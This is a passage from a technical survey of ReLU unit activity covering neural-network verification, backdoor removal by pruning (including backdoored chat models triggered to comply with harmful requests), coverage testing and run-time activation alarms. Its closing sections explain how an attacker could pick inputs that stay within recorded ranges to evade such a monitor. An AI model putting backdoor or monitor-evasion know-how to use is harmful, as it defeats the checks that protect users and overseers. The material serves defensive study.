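The product u × l is positive when both ends of the interval have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. Units 1, 2 and 3 would have penalties of about −0.96, −0.75 and −1.00, while a unit with an interval from −2 to 2 would have a penalty of about +1.00. Training lowers the total penalty, which moves intervals away from zero in either direction, and the formula does not favour inactive units over active ones.

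In deeper layers, plain intervals become too wide because they don't account for the inputs that units share. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an input z between 0 and 1 and two units that output 2 + z and 2 − z. Their sum is always 4, but the separate intervals give a range of 3 to 5. An improved calculation cancels such terms when the units are always on. In the last hidden layer of one digit network, it labelled an average of 43 units unstable, compared with 70 for plain intervals and 32 for the exact verifier. Neither calculation misses a truly unstable unit.

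The table compares networks trained with and without the penalty. All of them also had sparser weights and had their rarely switching units removed. The photographs are small colour images, and an image counts as "proved robust" if the proof finished within two minutes.

| Images and ε | Penalty | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved robust | Unstable units | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
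| Digits, 0.1 | No | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| Digits, 0.1 | Yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |
| Photographs, 2/255 | No | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% | 360 | 21.8 s |
| Photographs, 2/255 | Yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% | 234 | 13.5 s |
| Photographs, 8/255 | No | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% | 666 | 82.9 s |
| Photographs, 8/255 | Yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% | 54 | 22.3 s |

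Solving was 4 to 13 times faster on digits and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on photographs. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on digits but by about 10 points on photographs at the larger ε. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier of photographs may need more unstable units.

### Easier to verify, or more robust?

The proved share nearly tripled in the hardest setting, but it is only a lower limit on robust accuracy, because the verifier ran out of time on many images. Attacks and the failures that the verifier finds give an upper limit. At ε = 8/255, the true robust accuracy lies between 7.09% and 31.28% for the network without the penalty, and between 20.27% and 22.74% for the network with it. In all five settings that Xiao and colleagues tested, the range with the penalty falls inside the range without it. Their results therefore show that the penalty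 made robustness easier to measure, but not whether it made any of the networks more robust.

A network can be robust even when some of its units are unstable, and stable units don't guarantee robustness. In the small network, unit 2 is unstable at ε = 0.1, but the answer is still safe. A network with only unit 3, which is stable, and the output h₃ − 1.4 is not robust, because its output changes sign, falling from 0.1 at (0.5, 0.5) to −0.2 at (0.4, 0.4).

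The number of unstable units can change even when the function doesn't. For example, we can replace unit 3, whose input sum is z, with two units that output max(0, z − 1.5) and max(0, 1.5 − z). The first output minus the second, plus 1.5, always equals z. Both new units are unstable at ε = 0.1, so the verifier may have to check eight cases instead of two, even though the network gives the same answers for every valid image. A tool called Relusplitter uses this general idea to turn stable units into unstable ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems built with it, in which each altered network is equivalent to its original but harder to verify.

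Robust networks tend to have fewer unstable units. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares training methods and reports that adversarial training greatly reduces the share of unstable units, and that certified training, which aims directly at provable robustness, reduces it further. This could easily be a by-product of making the hidden values change less near each image, since fewer input sums would then cross zero.

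### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The field's annual competition is a good guide to what verifiers can handle. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the main track had 3,373 problems. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

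Progress is clearest on a set of 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Reluplex* became known for its results on these networks. Verification originally took seconds to days, and some problems were left unfinished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

Robustness remains harder to prove for photographs. Ladner and colleagues also report on six recent classifiers trained for provable robustness. At ε = 8/255, the best of these had a proved robust accuracy of 35.49% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.19%. Both figures are well above those of Xiao and colleagues, though the networks differed and the time limit was 1,000 seconds. Across the six, about 5% of 60,000 attempted proofs ran out of time. The winner was weaker on a set of 60 problems drawn from these networks and chosen to include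 many slow ones, settling 63% of them.

Here too, provable robustness can differ from actual robustness. At ε = 2/255, a wider network had a lower proved accuracy than a narrower one (60.28% against 66.04%), but the verifier ran out of time on more of its images (14.33% against 6.58%). If all the unfinished images were robust, the wider network would have the higher robust accuracy.

Network size still seriously limits verification. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for it allow changes to only a single pixel. The competition's two standard image transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, while GPT-2 Small has 124 million. Verifiers also contain bugs. The organisers counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for the verifier in fourth place.

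### Random noise and the number of units

A different kind of guarantee covers random changes and requires no case-by-case search. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, considers a network with d inputs, n units in total and a yes-or-no answer. A random change of length r, equally likely to point in any direction, leaves the answer the same with probability

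P(same answer) ≥ 1 − n × exp(−a²d ÷ 2r²)

Here a is the distance from the input to the nearest boundary at which a unit switches or the answer changes. If r is smaller than a, no change of that length can alter the answer, even one chosen by an attacker. For larger r, the proof limits the chance that a random change alters the answer. The boundaries divide the space of inputs into regions with at most n flat sides each, and within a region every unit keeps its state and the answer is constant. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given line, so the change rarely carries the input far towards a particular side. The exponential term limits the chance of crossing one side, and multiplying it by n limits the chance of crossing any of them.

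The guarantee falls only mildly as the number of units grows. For a digit image with 784 pixels and a = 0.2r, it is 99.995% with 300 units, 99.95% with 3,000, and still about 95% with 300,000.

The distance a matters much more. If it halves to 0.1r, the formula gives a negative number even for 300 units and guarantees nothing. Extra units usually add boundaries and may bring the nearest one closer, so comparing networks by n alone is unreliable unless a stays the same. In the first digit network of Xiao and colleagues, about 1,500 units could switch within the allowed change to an average image, so the nearest boundary may be very close. Kůrková notes that the argument doesn't extend to convolutional networks.

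The bound doesn't measure robustness, either. A unit that is off on every possible input never switches, so it adds no boundary, but it is still included in n. Removing such units raises the guarantee even though, by the deletion argument, the network's answers stay the same.

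## Backdoored classifiers: units that are silent on ordinary inputs

Formal verification usually covers small changes to a given image. A backdoor's trigger can be a large, visible object, such as a pair of sunglasses, that appears in none of the buyer's test images. The units that respond to the trigger may then stay at or near zero throughout the tests.

The two-pixel unit with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5 outputs 0 on images where the two brightnesses add up to 1.2 or less. But if a trigger turns both pixels fully white, the unit outputs 0.5. With an outgoing weight of 20 to one class, it then adds 10 points to that class's score, which may be enough to outweigh the rest of the image. A buyer who records which units fire on clean images can't tell this unit from a useless one.

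### Removing the quietest units first

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) asked whether a defender could exploit this silence. In their scenario, a buyer pays an outsider to train a network and has only clean inputs to check it with. Gu and colleagues had already found that triggers activate units that are inactive on clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in two networks of their own.

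They reproduced three published attacks. A face recognition network, trained on pictures of 1,283 people, identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech network misclassified spoken digits when the recording contained a certain noise pattern. A traffic-sign network misclassified signs with a sticky note on them. On clean inputs the three networks were right 97.8%, 99% and 85% of the time, so the buyer would have had little reason to suspect them after ordinary testing.

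The defence needs no training. The buyer runs the clean inputs through the network and records the average output of each unit in the last convolutional layer. (A unit here is a whole filter, as in Zhang and colleagues' work on sensitivity.) The buyer then removes units one at a time, starting with the lowest average, and checks the accuracy on clean inputs after each removal. Liu and colleagues stopped when that accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. By then the backdoor's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

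### Three phases of removal

The removals fell roughly into three phases. The first units removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them affected neither the accuracy nor the backdoor, as expected from the deletion argument. The next units were active only on triggered inputs, and removing them disabled the backdoor while clean accuracy held up. The last units were active on clean inputs, and accuracy began to fall as they were removed.

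The backdoor's success rate dropped sharply only after the defence had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's units, depending on the network. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. The buyer doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure the backdoor's success rate and have to keep removing units until clean accuracy falls.

Unused units will not necessarily be removed before backdoor units, since both are quiet on clean inputs. The backdoor units may have fired slightly on clean inputs and so ranked a little higher, or there may have been many of them and the backdoor needed only a few. Either way, most of the quiet units in these networks seem to have been harmless, so a large number of silent units would have been poor evidence of a backdoor.

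### Backdoors in shared units

The method relies on the backdoor having its own units, but a backdoor can also use ordinary ones. A ReLU unit can output any positive number, so a trigger can make an ordinary unit fire more strongly, or silence one that would otherwise have fired. Liu and colleagues built versions of their three networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same units, and removing quiet units no longer worked as a defence. In the face network, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. In the speech network, lowering the backdoor's success rate to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

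What a defender would like to know is how much the trigger changes each unit's output. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use a measure of this from earlier work. For a unit with output h,

trigger-activated change = average over clean inputs x of [h(x with trigger) − h(x)]

Suppose that the layer of four units from the discussion of dormancy belongs to a backdoored network.

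| Unit | Mean output on clean inputs | Mean output with the trigger | Trigger-activated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 3.01 | 3.00 |
| C | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| D | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0 |

Pruning the quietest units first removes A, which does nothing, and then B, which carries half of the backdoor's signal. The other half is in C, which is also used for clean inputs. C therefore ranks well above B by activity on clean inputs, although the trigger affects them equally.

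Shared units also occur when attackers make no special effort to create them. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) took image classifiers with six kinds of backdoor, set one filter at a time to zero and measured how the error changed on clean and on triggered images. Some filters mattered only to the backdoor, some only to clean images, and some to both. Removing a filter that mattered to both weakened the backdoor but also increased the error on clean images.

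### Why the defence adds retraining

If the whole network is only retrained on clean data, the backdoor may survive in the weights of units that are dead on that data, because those units get no gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore combined pruning with retraining. Their method, fine-pruning, removes the units that are least active on clean data and then retrains the remaining network on clean data. Pruning can remove units used only by the backdoor. Any units that the backdoor shares with clean inputs are active during retraining, so their weights can change.

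The table gives the backdoor's success rate in all three networks. (The starting figures differ slightly from those above because the paper rounds them differently in different places.)

| Network | Where the backdoor sits | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly separate units | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared units | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Mostly separate units | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
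| Speech | Shared units | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Mostly separate units | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared units | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as retraining alone in every row, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign backdoor looks hardest to remove partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for that attack, whereas the other two attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer.

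The first row does not fit well with the explanation about gradients. If the face network's backdoor sat in units that clean inputs never activate, retraining alone should have left it mostly intact, but it removed the backdoor completely. Retraining also changes other layers, which may send different inputs to the silent units or make less use of their outputs, and some of those units may not have been entirely silent. The effect of retraining also varies widely between set-ups. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) retrained classifiers that carried the same type of backdoor and had been trained on the same collection of small photographs. Retraining removed the backdoor from all 11 networks in one set-up, but from only one of eight in the other.

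### What removal costs a clean network

A buyer who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor may apply the defence as a precaution, so its effect on a clean network matters too. Xu and colleagues ran eight defences on "twins" of backdoored classifiers, trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a network with no backdoor by 3.79 percentage points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. The loss of accuracy clearly depends on how much clean data the defender has, but these figures don't separate the effect of losing quiet units from that of retraining on very few images.

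Some published figures for the accuracy lost to defences are also misleading because of how the networks were trained. In BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, a training setting for three of the sixteen attacks never lowers the learning rate, which leaves the backdoored networks less accurate than they could be. Any defence that includes retraining then recovers some of the missing accuracy, so the defence itself appears to improve accuracy. Three defences, including fine-pruning, raised the accuracy of the twins by an average of 1.84 points with that setting, but lowered it by 0.78 points with the suite's usual setting.

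Something similar may have happened in the 2018 experiment. Fine-pruning raised the traffic-sign network's clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%, but retraining alone raised it to 85.7%.

### Other ways of choosing units

Later defences identify backdoor units by other signs. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) perturbs the units' weights in the direction that most harms the network's performance, then removes the most sensitive units. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) needs no data. It uses the weights to estimate how strongly each filter can amplify a change in its input, and removes those that can amplify it most. Entropy-based pruning, as *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) describes it, uses the distribution of the units' input sums, which in backdoor units differs between clean and poisoned data.

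Li, Jiang and Yi use the size of a filter's weights to look for backdoors. Training usually penalizes large weights, so weights that contribute little tend to shrink. A filter that does little for clean images but still has large weights may therefore have another function. In their backdoored networks, most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to clean images. But some attacks leave backdoor filters with small weights, and the method then needs an extra step to expose them.

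All of these scores estimate the trigger-activated change indirectly, because a defender can't calculate it without the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues report that the scores from fine-pruning, ANP, CLP and several later methods often agree poorly with the actual change. Their own method looks for a shift in the last hidden layer rather than ranking units by activity. For each class, it calculates the smallest single shift that would push every clean image into that class. A class that needs an unusually small shift is probably the attacker's target, and the defender then retrains the network to give correct answers in spite of that shift. Iwahana and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on three image datasets.

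Published results can also make a selection rule look better than it would be in practice. ANP removes units whose sensitivity exceeds a cut-off. Xu and colleagues note that the benchmark picks this cut-off by checking how well the backdoor still works on the test data, which no real defender could do. When the cut-off was chosen without that information, ANP reduced a clean network's performance by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

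### Comparisons on models that describe images

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several of these rules on two much larger models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. Given an image and a question, both models answer in text. The attacker had altered only the adapter, a small component that converts image features into a form the language model can use, so that a trigger in the image produced a fixed phrase. The researchers tested six types of attack on two tasks, writing captions and answering questions. The table shows the backdoor's average success rate over the six attacks.

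| Defence | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Retraining only | 83% | 96% | 51% | 17% |
| Fine-pruning (quietest units, then retraining) | 27% | 47% | 44% | 52% |
| ANP (most sensitive units) | 53% | 53% | 99% | 99% |
| CLP (strongest amplifiers) | 32% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

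Choosing the quietest units did better on average than either of the other selection rules, but only fine-pruning includes retraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. On LLaVA, retraining alone did little, so removing quiet units probably accounts for much of the benefit there. The low figure for retraining alone on Qwen's questions is misleading because, in the worst case, the model's score on clean questions fell from 84% to 9%. After fine-pruning, that score stayed at 84% or higher under all six attacks.

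Fine-pruning's results also varied widely around these averages. It brought the success rate below 5% in only 8 of the 24 combinations of model, task and attack. In the captioning task, it cut the success rate of a simple visible trigger to 0.6% on LLaVA but left the same type of attack at 97% on Qwen. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether fine-pruning has worked.

Yang and colleagues' own method removes directions of change in the weights rather than selected units. It compares how the suspect training changed the adapter's weights with how a few steps of clean training change the public original, so it requires a trusted copy of the model from before the suspect training. Most of the main directions of change coincide, but one or a few are nearly at right angles to anything in the clean training, and the method removes those. In the researchers' own tests, this cut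 the backdoor's success to zero. When they kept only those directions and discarded the other changes, the backdoor mostly failed too, so it depended partly on what the model had learned for its ordinary task. This is more evidence against a separate set of backdoor units.

### Language models

The activation functions in current language models almost never output exactly zero, so a defender could at best look for units that are unusually weak on clean text. The recent comparisons mostly test other criteria. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) removed attention heads, which combine information from different words, rather than hidden units. They trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, and measured how often the model classified triggered negative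 reviews as positive.

With the sentence-structure trigger, retraining alone left that rate at 41.7%. Removing heads as well lowered it to between 31.7% and 37.5%, depending on which of six methods was used to choose them. Removing the heads with the smallest gradients on clean data worked best (31.7%). Removing the heads that varied least gave 37.4%, about the same as removing heads at random and combining several such models (37.5%). With the style trigger, the best selection method lowered the rate to 28.1%, but retraining at a higher learning rate lowered it to 28.2% without removing any heads. The choice of heads seems to have mattered little in this model.

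Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, got a much larger effect by choosing units in nearly the opposite way. Their triggers made chat models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The method first searches for text strings that have the same effect as the unknown trigger. It then estimates the trigger-activated change by comparing each unit's average activity with and without those strings, and greatly weakens the about 0.1% of units that change most.

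Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 65.2% of the time on average across five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four types of backdoor. Three methods that remove parts of the model by other criteria (a general compression technique, an earlier defence called PURE, and a method that uses gradients) left the success rate at 29.9%, 31.8% and 31.1%. Retraining for safety left it at 22.6% on average, but the rate was 1% to 3% on three of the models and more than 50% on the other two. Li, Han and colleagues' method reduced it to 2.9%, and to 2.5% when they tested it with the attackers' original triggers, which looked nothing like the strings the search had found. The models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance on average.

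The researchers chose their method's thresholds separately for each model, and no outside group has confirmed the result yet. But the method worked by looking for units that respond to something like the trigger, regardless of how active they are on ordinary text. A defender who ranks units by their activity on clean data doesn't measure that response.

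## Test coverage and run-time alarms based on unit activity

A buyer could look for inputs that activate the units that stay silent on clean inputs, instead of removing those units. Software engineers do something similar when they measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. A faulty line does no visible harm until it runs, so they write more tests if some lines never run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because nearly the same code processes every input and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Several groups have therefore measured the share of units that fire.

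### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced this measure and called it neuron coverage. For a set of tests and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds t on at least one test) ÷ (all units)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test activates above a threshold, as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. With ReLU units and a threshold of 0, the uncovered units are exactly those that are dead (output 0) on every test. No test can cover a unit that is dead on every valid input, so coverage may stay below 100% however good the tests are.

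Tests can also reach 100% coverage and still miss a fault. For example, the three-unit network from the discussion of verification has the output h₃ − 2h₂ − 5h₁, and its answer is "yes" when the output is positive. Suppose the right answer is "no" only when the first pixel is brighter than the second by more than 0.9.

| Image | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
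| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.7 | no | no |
| (0.9, 0.15) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.15 | yes | yes |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | no | yes |

A tester who tries only (0.5, 0.5) covers two of the three units. Adding (1, 0) brings coverage to 100%, and the network gets both images right. But it gets (0.9, 0.1) wrong, and a tester guided by coverage has no reason to try that image because all three units have already fired.

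Later measures use the range of outputs each unit produced on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts how often the tests push a unit above its highest recorded output or below its lowest, and strong activation coverage counts only the units pushed above the highest.

If unit 1's recorded range is 0 to 0.5 and k is 4, the two tests reach only the lowest and highest sections, so the tester would know that the middle two are untested. Adding the image (0.9, 0.15), which the network answers correctly, would cover the second section. But the network answers (0.9, 0.1) incorrectly, and that image falls in the same section, so the tests can cover the section without finding the error. Finer sections make such a miss less likely but need more tests.

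Real networks can also reach full coverage without any wrong answers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 correctly answered texts through versions of BERT trained for classification. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0.25.

### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. Checking answers by hand takes a lot of work, so they looked for inputs on which the three networks for a task disagreed, because a disagreement means that at least one of them is probably wrong.

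The search starts from an input that all three networks classify the same way, say as class c. It picks one network at random, along with a unit that hasn't yet fired, and changes the input in small steps to increase

(other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (chosen network's score for c) + λ₂ × (output of the silent unit)

The first two terms favor inputs on which the networks disagree, and the third favors inputs that activate the silent unit. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the terms. Limits on the changes keep the inputs realistic, for example by letting the search change only a photograph's brightness. Starting from 2,000 inputs per task, the search found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. In one, slightly darkening a road scene made a steering network turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

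Pei and colleagues also showed that code coverage is uninformative. Ten random inputs ran every line of code in all 15 cases, but covered only 0.3% to 33.1% of the units at a threshold of 0.75. This result doesn't show that covering more units exposes more faults. In a more relevant experiment, they switched the coverage term on and off in three runs on the digit networks.

| Run | Coverage without the term | Coverage with it | Disagreements without the term | Disagreements with it |
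|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 871 | 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 789 | 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 734 | 658 |

Trying to increase coverage raised it by little more than one percentage point and produced 10 to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues argue that the inputs were more diverse, and that diversity matters more than number because many disagreements can have the same cause. But they measured diversity by how much each image's pixels differed from those of the starting image, and a larger difference doesn't necessarily reveal a different kind of fault.

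They also retrained the digit networks with 100 of the generated images, which improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding random or adversarial images did. The search optimized for both disagreement and coverage, so this gain can't be attributed to coverage alone.

### Does higher coverage go with robustness?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised a similar doubt about this line of work. It argues that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found because the searches were already looking for errors.

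Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, made a much larger comparison. They trained 25 image classifiers on handwritten digits or small colour photographs, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on each method's adversarial images, which gave 100 networks in all. They measured each network's coverage on the ordinary test images and estimated its adversarial robustness. One of their estimates, the CLEVER score, approximates the smallest change to an image that can alter the network's answer.

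They compared coverage with robustness using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares networks in pairs. It is 1 if the network with higher coverage is always the more robust of the pair, and −1 if it is always the less robust. The correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score was between −0.16 and −0.29. Ignoring ties, this means the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 58 to 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with their other robustness estimate, which bounds how strongly a network can amplify a change in its input. The only positive correlation, between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on photographs, was weak.

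Every network for a given data set received the same test images, so the differences in coverage come from the networks. Networks that left more units below the threshold on ordinary images tended to be slightly more robust. The inactive units may not have caused this, because the networks also had different designs and three quarters of them had been retrained on adversarial images. Adversarial training produced more zeros in Suri and Evans's classifier, so it could have both lowered coverage and raised robustness here.

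Testers care more about whether better tests lead to a better network, so Dong and colleagues also compared how much the adversarial images raised coverage with how much retraining on those images improved robustness. They found no correlation for nearly all coverage measures and a negative correlation for one based on the most active units in each layer.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) added a reward for higher neuron coverage to existing attacks, so that the attacks searched for images that activate more units as well as cause errors. The resulting test sets exposed fewer faults, their images looked less natural, and the wrong answers were more concentrated in certain classes. An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, and changes that activate more units don't necessarily move the image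 towards a wrong answer.

According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided search and found that the networks didn't improve as coverage rose. The search was also less effective than a standard gradient-based attack.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, studied a network that finds people in crowded scenes. They altered images and collected those that sharply reduced its performance. In one version of the experiment they kept all of these images, and in the other only those that also raised coverage. Retraining on the collected images improved performance over the original network by an average of 26% to 64%, depending on the kind of robustness tested. They found no evidence that selecting for coverage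 helped.

### Measures of whole layers

Supporters of coverage testing have mostly replied that the early measures were too crude. Those measures count the units that pass a threshold, without recording how strongly each unit fires or how units work together. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, look at the units that matter most to the network's behaviour and report that this helps judge how varied a test set is.

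Yuan and colleagues (2023) went further with NLC, a measure based on how the outputs in a layer vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, explain the calculation. For a layer of m units,

NLC of the layer = (1/m²) × Σ |covariance of hᵢ and hⱼ|

where the sum runs over all pairs of units, including each unit paired with itself. The covariance is large when two units' outputs vary widely and in step. Adding up the layers gives a figure for the whole network. NLC needs no threshold, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiments it outperformed the older measures.

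Kim and colleagues object that NLC isn't really a measure of coverage, because adding a test can lower it. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the variance stays at 100 if the tests with outputs of 10 and −10 come first, but ends at 62.5 if they come last. On ImageNet photographs, reordering the same tests changed NLC by up to 10.42%. The last layer also contributed more than 89% of the total in every network Kim and colleagues examined, so NLC mostly describes that layer.

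Kim and colleagues also dispute the standard by which Yuan and colleagues judged the measures, which assumes that a more diverse test set should score higher. A set of 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs was supposed to be less diverse than 10,000 different photographs. But if the 100 are well chosen, the copies produce nearly the same spread of unit activity as the 10,000 different photographs. Kim and colleagues do accept the design of another of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which used NLC to guide the search for new tests.

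Ren and colleagues applied these measures to transformers, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They added two kinds of altered text to the 5,000 texts the model had answered correctly, and compared the effects on coverage. Both kinds had small changes to letters or words, but only one kind made the model answer wrongly. Averaged over all measures and model types, the harmful changes raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones did, so most of the rise came from the texts being new. NLC fell whenever they added the harmful texts, which is behaviour of the kind Kim and colleagues had predicted.

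Among the newer measures, causality-aware coverage did best. It counts the connections between units that the tests reveal through statistical dependence. In models like Llama 2, it rose by 0.006 with the harmful texts and by 0.001 with the harmless ones. The relative difference is large, but both increases are tiny.

Ren and colleagues see more value in coverage as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, coverage correctly ranked a varied set of texts above two sets of near-copies, and the larger set of near-copies above the smaller. Kim and colleagues dispute much the same standard for judging coverage. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the search for new tests, the search found slightly more errors (the paper gives the increase as both 3.35% and 4.56%).

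Coverage may therefore help a tester notice that a test set is repetitive. It could also identify units that clean tests never activate, some of which might belong to a backdoor. But there is little evidence that raising coverage makes a network more robust.

### From test coverage to alarms

A monitor can also use the same records while a network is in service. It compares the network's activity on each new input with the activity recorded in training, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the underlying idea that errors on unfamiliar inputs are more likely when units are in states they rarely enter on familiar ones.

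A simple alarm of this kind works as follows.

1. Run the training inputs through the network and sort them by answer, keeping only the right answers.
2. For each answer, record the lowest and highest output of every unit.
3. Run a new input through the network and note the answer.
4. Raise an alarm if any unit's output lies outside its recorded range for that answer.

In the three-unit network, the images whose correct answer is "no" give h₁ between 0.3 and 0.5, h₂ between 0 and 0.2, and h₃ between 0.9 and 1.2. On (0.9, 0.1), the network wrongly answers "no" with h₁ at 0.2, and the alarm goes off because this is below the range recorded for "no". Neuron coverage missed this fault because all three units had already fired.

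The network is small enough that the alarm's performance can be calculated exactly. If each pixel's brightness is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the network is wrong on 2.15% of images, always by outputting "no" when the correct output is "yes". The alarm catches 86% of these mistakes. If the records of the ranges are complete, it never goes off when the output is correct.

### False alarms

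Real records are incomplete, because a new input can exceed the highest value in any finite sample. Suppose the record for an answer contains N inputs, and a new input comes from the same source. The chance that it gives a particular unit its highest or lowest output so far is at most 2/(N + 1). For a network with m units,

chance of a false alarm ≤ 2m ÷ (N + 1)

With three units and 599 recorded inputs, this is at most 1%. One of Pei and colleagues' digit networks has 268 units, and its training data contain about 6,000 images of each digit, so the limit is about 9%. Larger networks need many more recorded inputs or a less sensitive rule, such as raising an alarm only when many units leave their ranges.

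Ren and colleagues' data suggest how serious this could be in a language model. Their 5,000 correctly answered texts pushed half of BERT's units above the highest output recorded in training. By their definition, BERT has about 64,500 units, so each text caused an average of at least six crossings. A few unusual texts might account for most of these, but an alarm that reacted to every crossing would probably go off often. (If the ranges had come from all the training data, chance alone would account for at most about 17% of the units, so a fuller record might help.)

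Such an alarm might also fail to distinguish an attack from a typing error. In BERT and similar models, adding the harmlessly altered texts raised the share of units above their recorded maximum by 19.4 percentage points, and adding the successful attacks raised it by 20.1. These figures suggest that activity outside the recorded range is mainly a sign of unfamiliar text, but they describe whole sets of texts and don't give a detection rate for single inputs.

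### Inputs chosen to avoid the alarm

In the three-unit network, an attacker who knows the recorded ranges can choose the image (0.95, 0.08). The difference in brightness is 0.87, so the right answer is "yes", but the network outputs −0.75, which means "no". The units' outputs are 0.32, 0.13 and 1.11, all within the ranges for "no". The alarm catches 86% of random mistakes but none in this part of the image space, so an attacker can avoid it by always choosing images from there.

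In a larger network, an attacker could find such inputs by adapting Pei and colleagues' search, which combines a term that changes the answer with a term that raises a unit's output. The attacker could replace the second term with a penalty for any unit that leaves its range. Attacks designed for a particular defence also broke several defences based on sparse activations, so a detection rate measured on ordinary attacks is probably too high.

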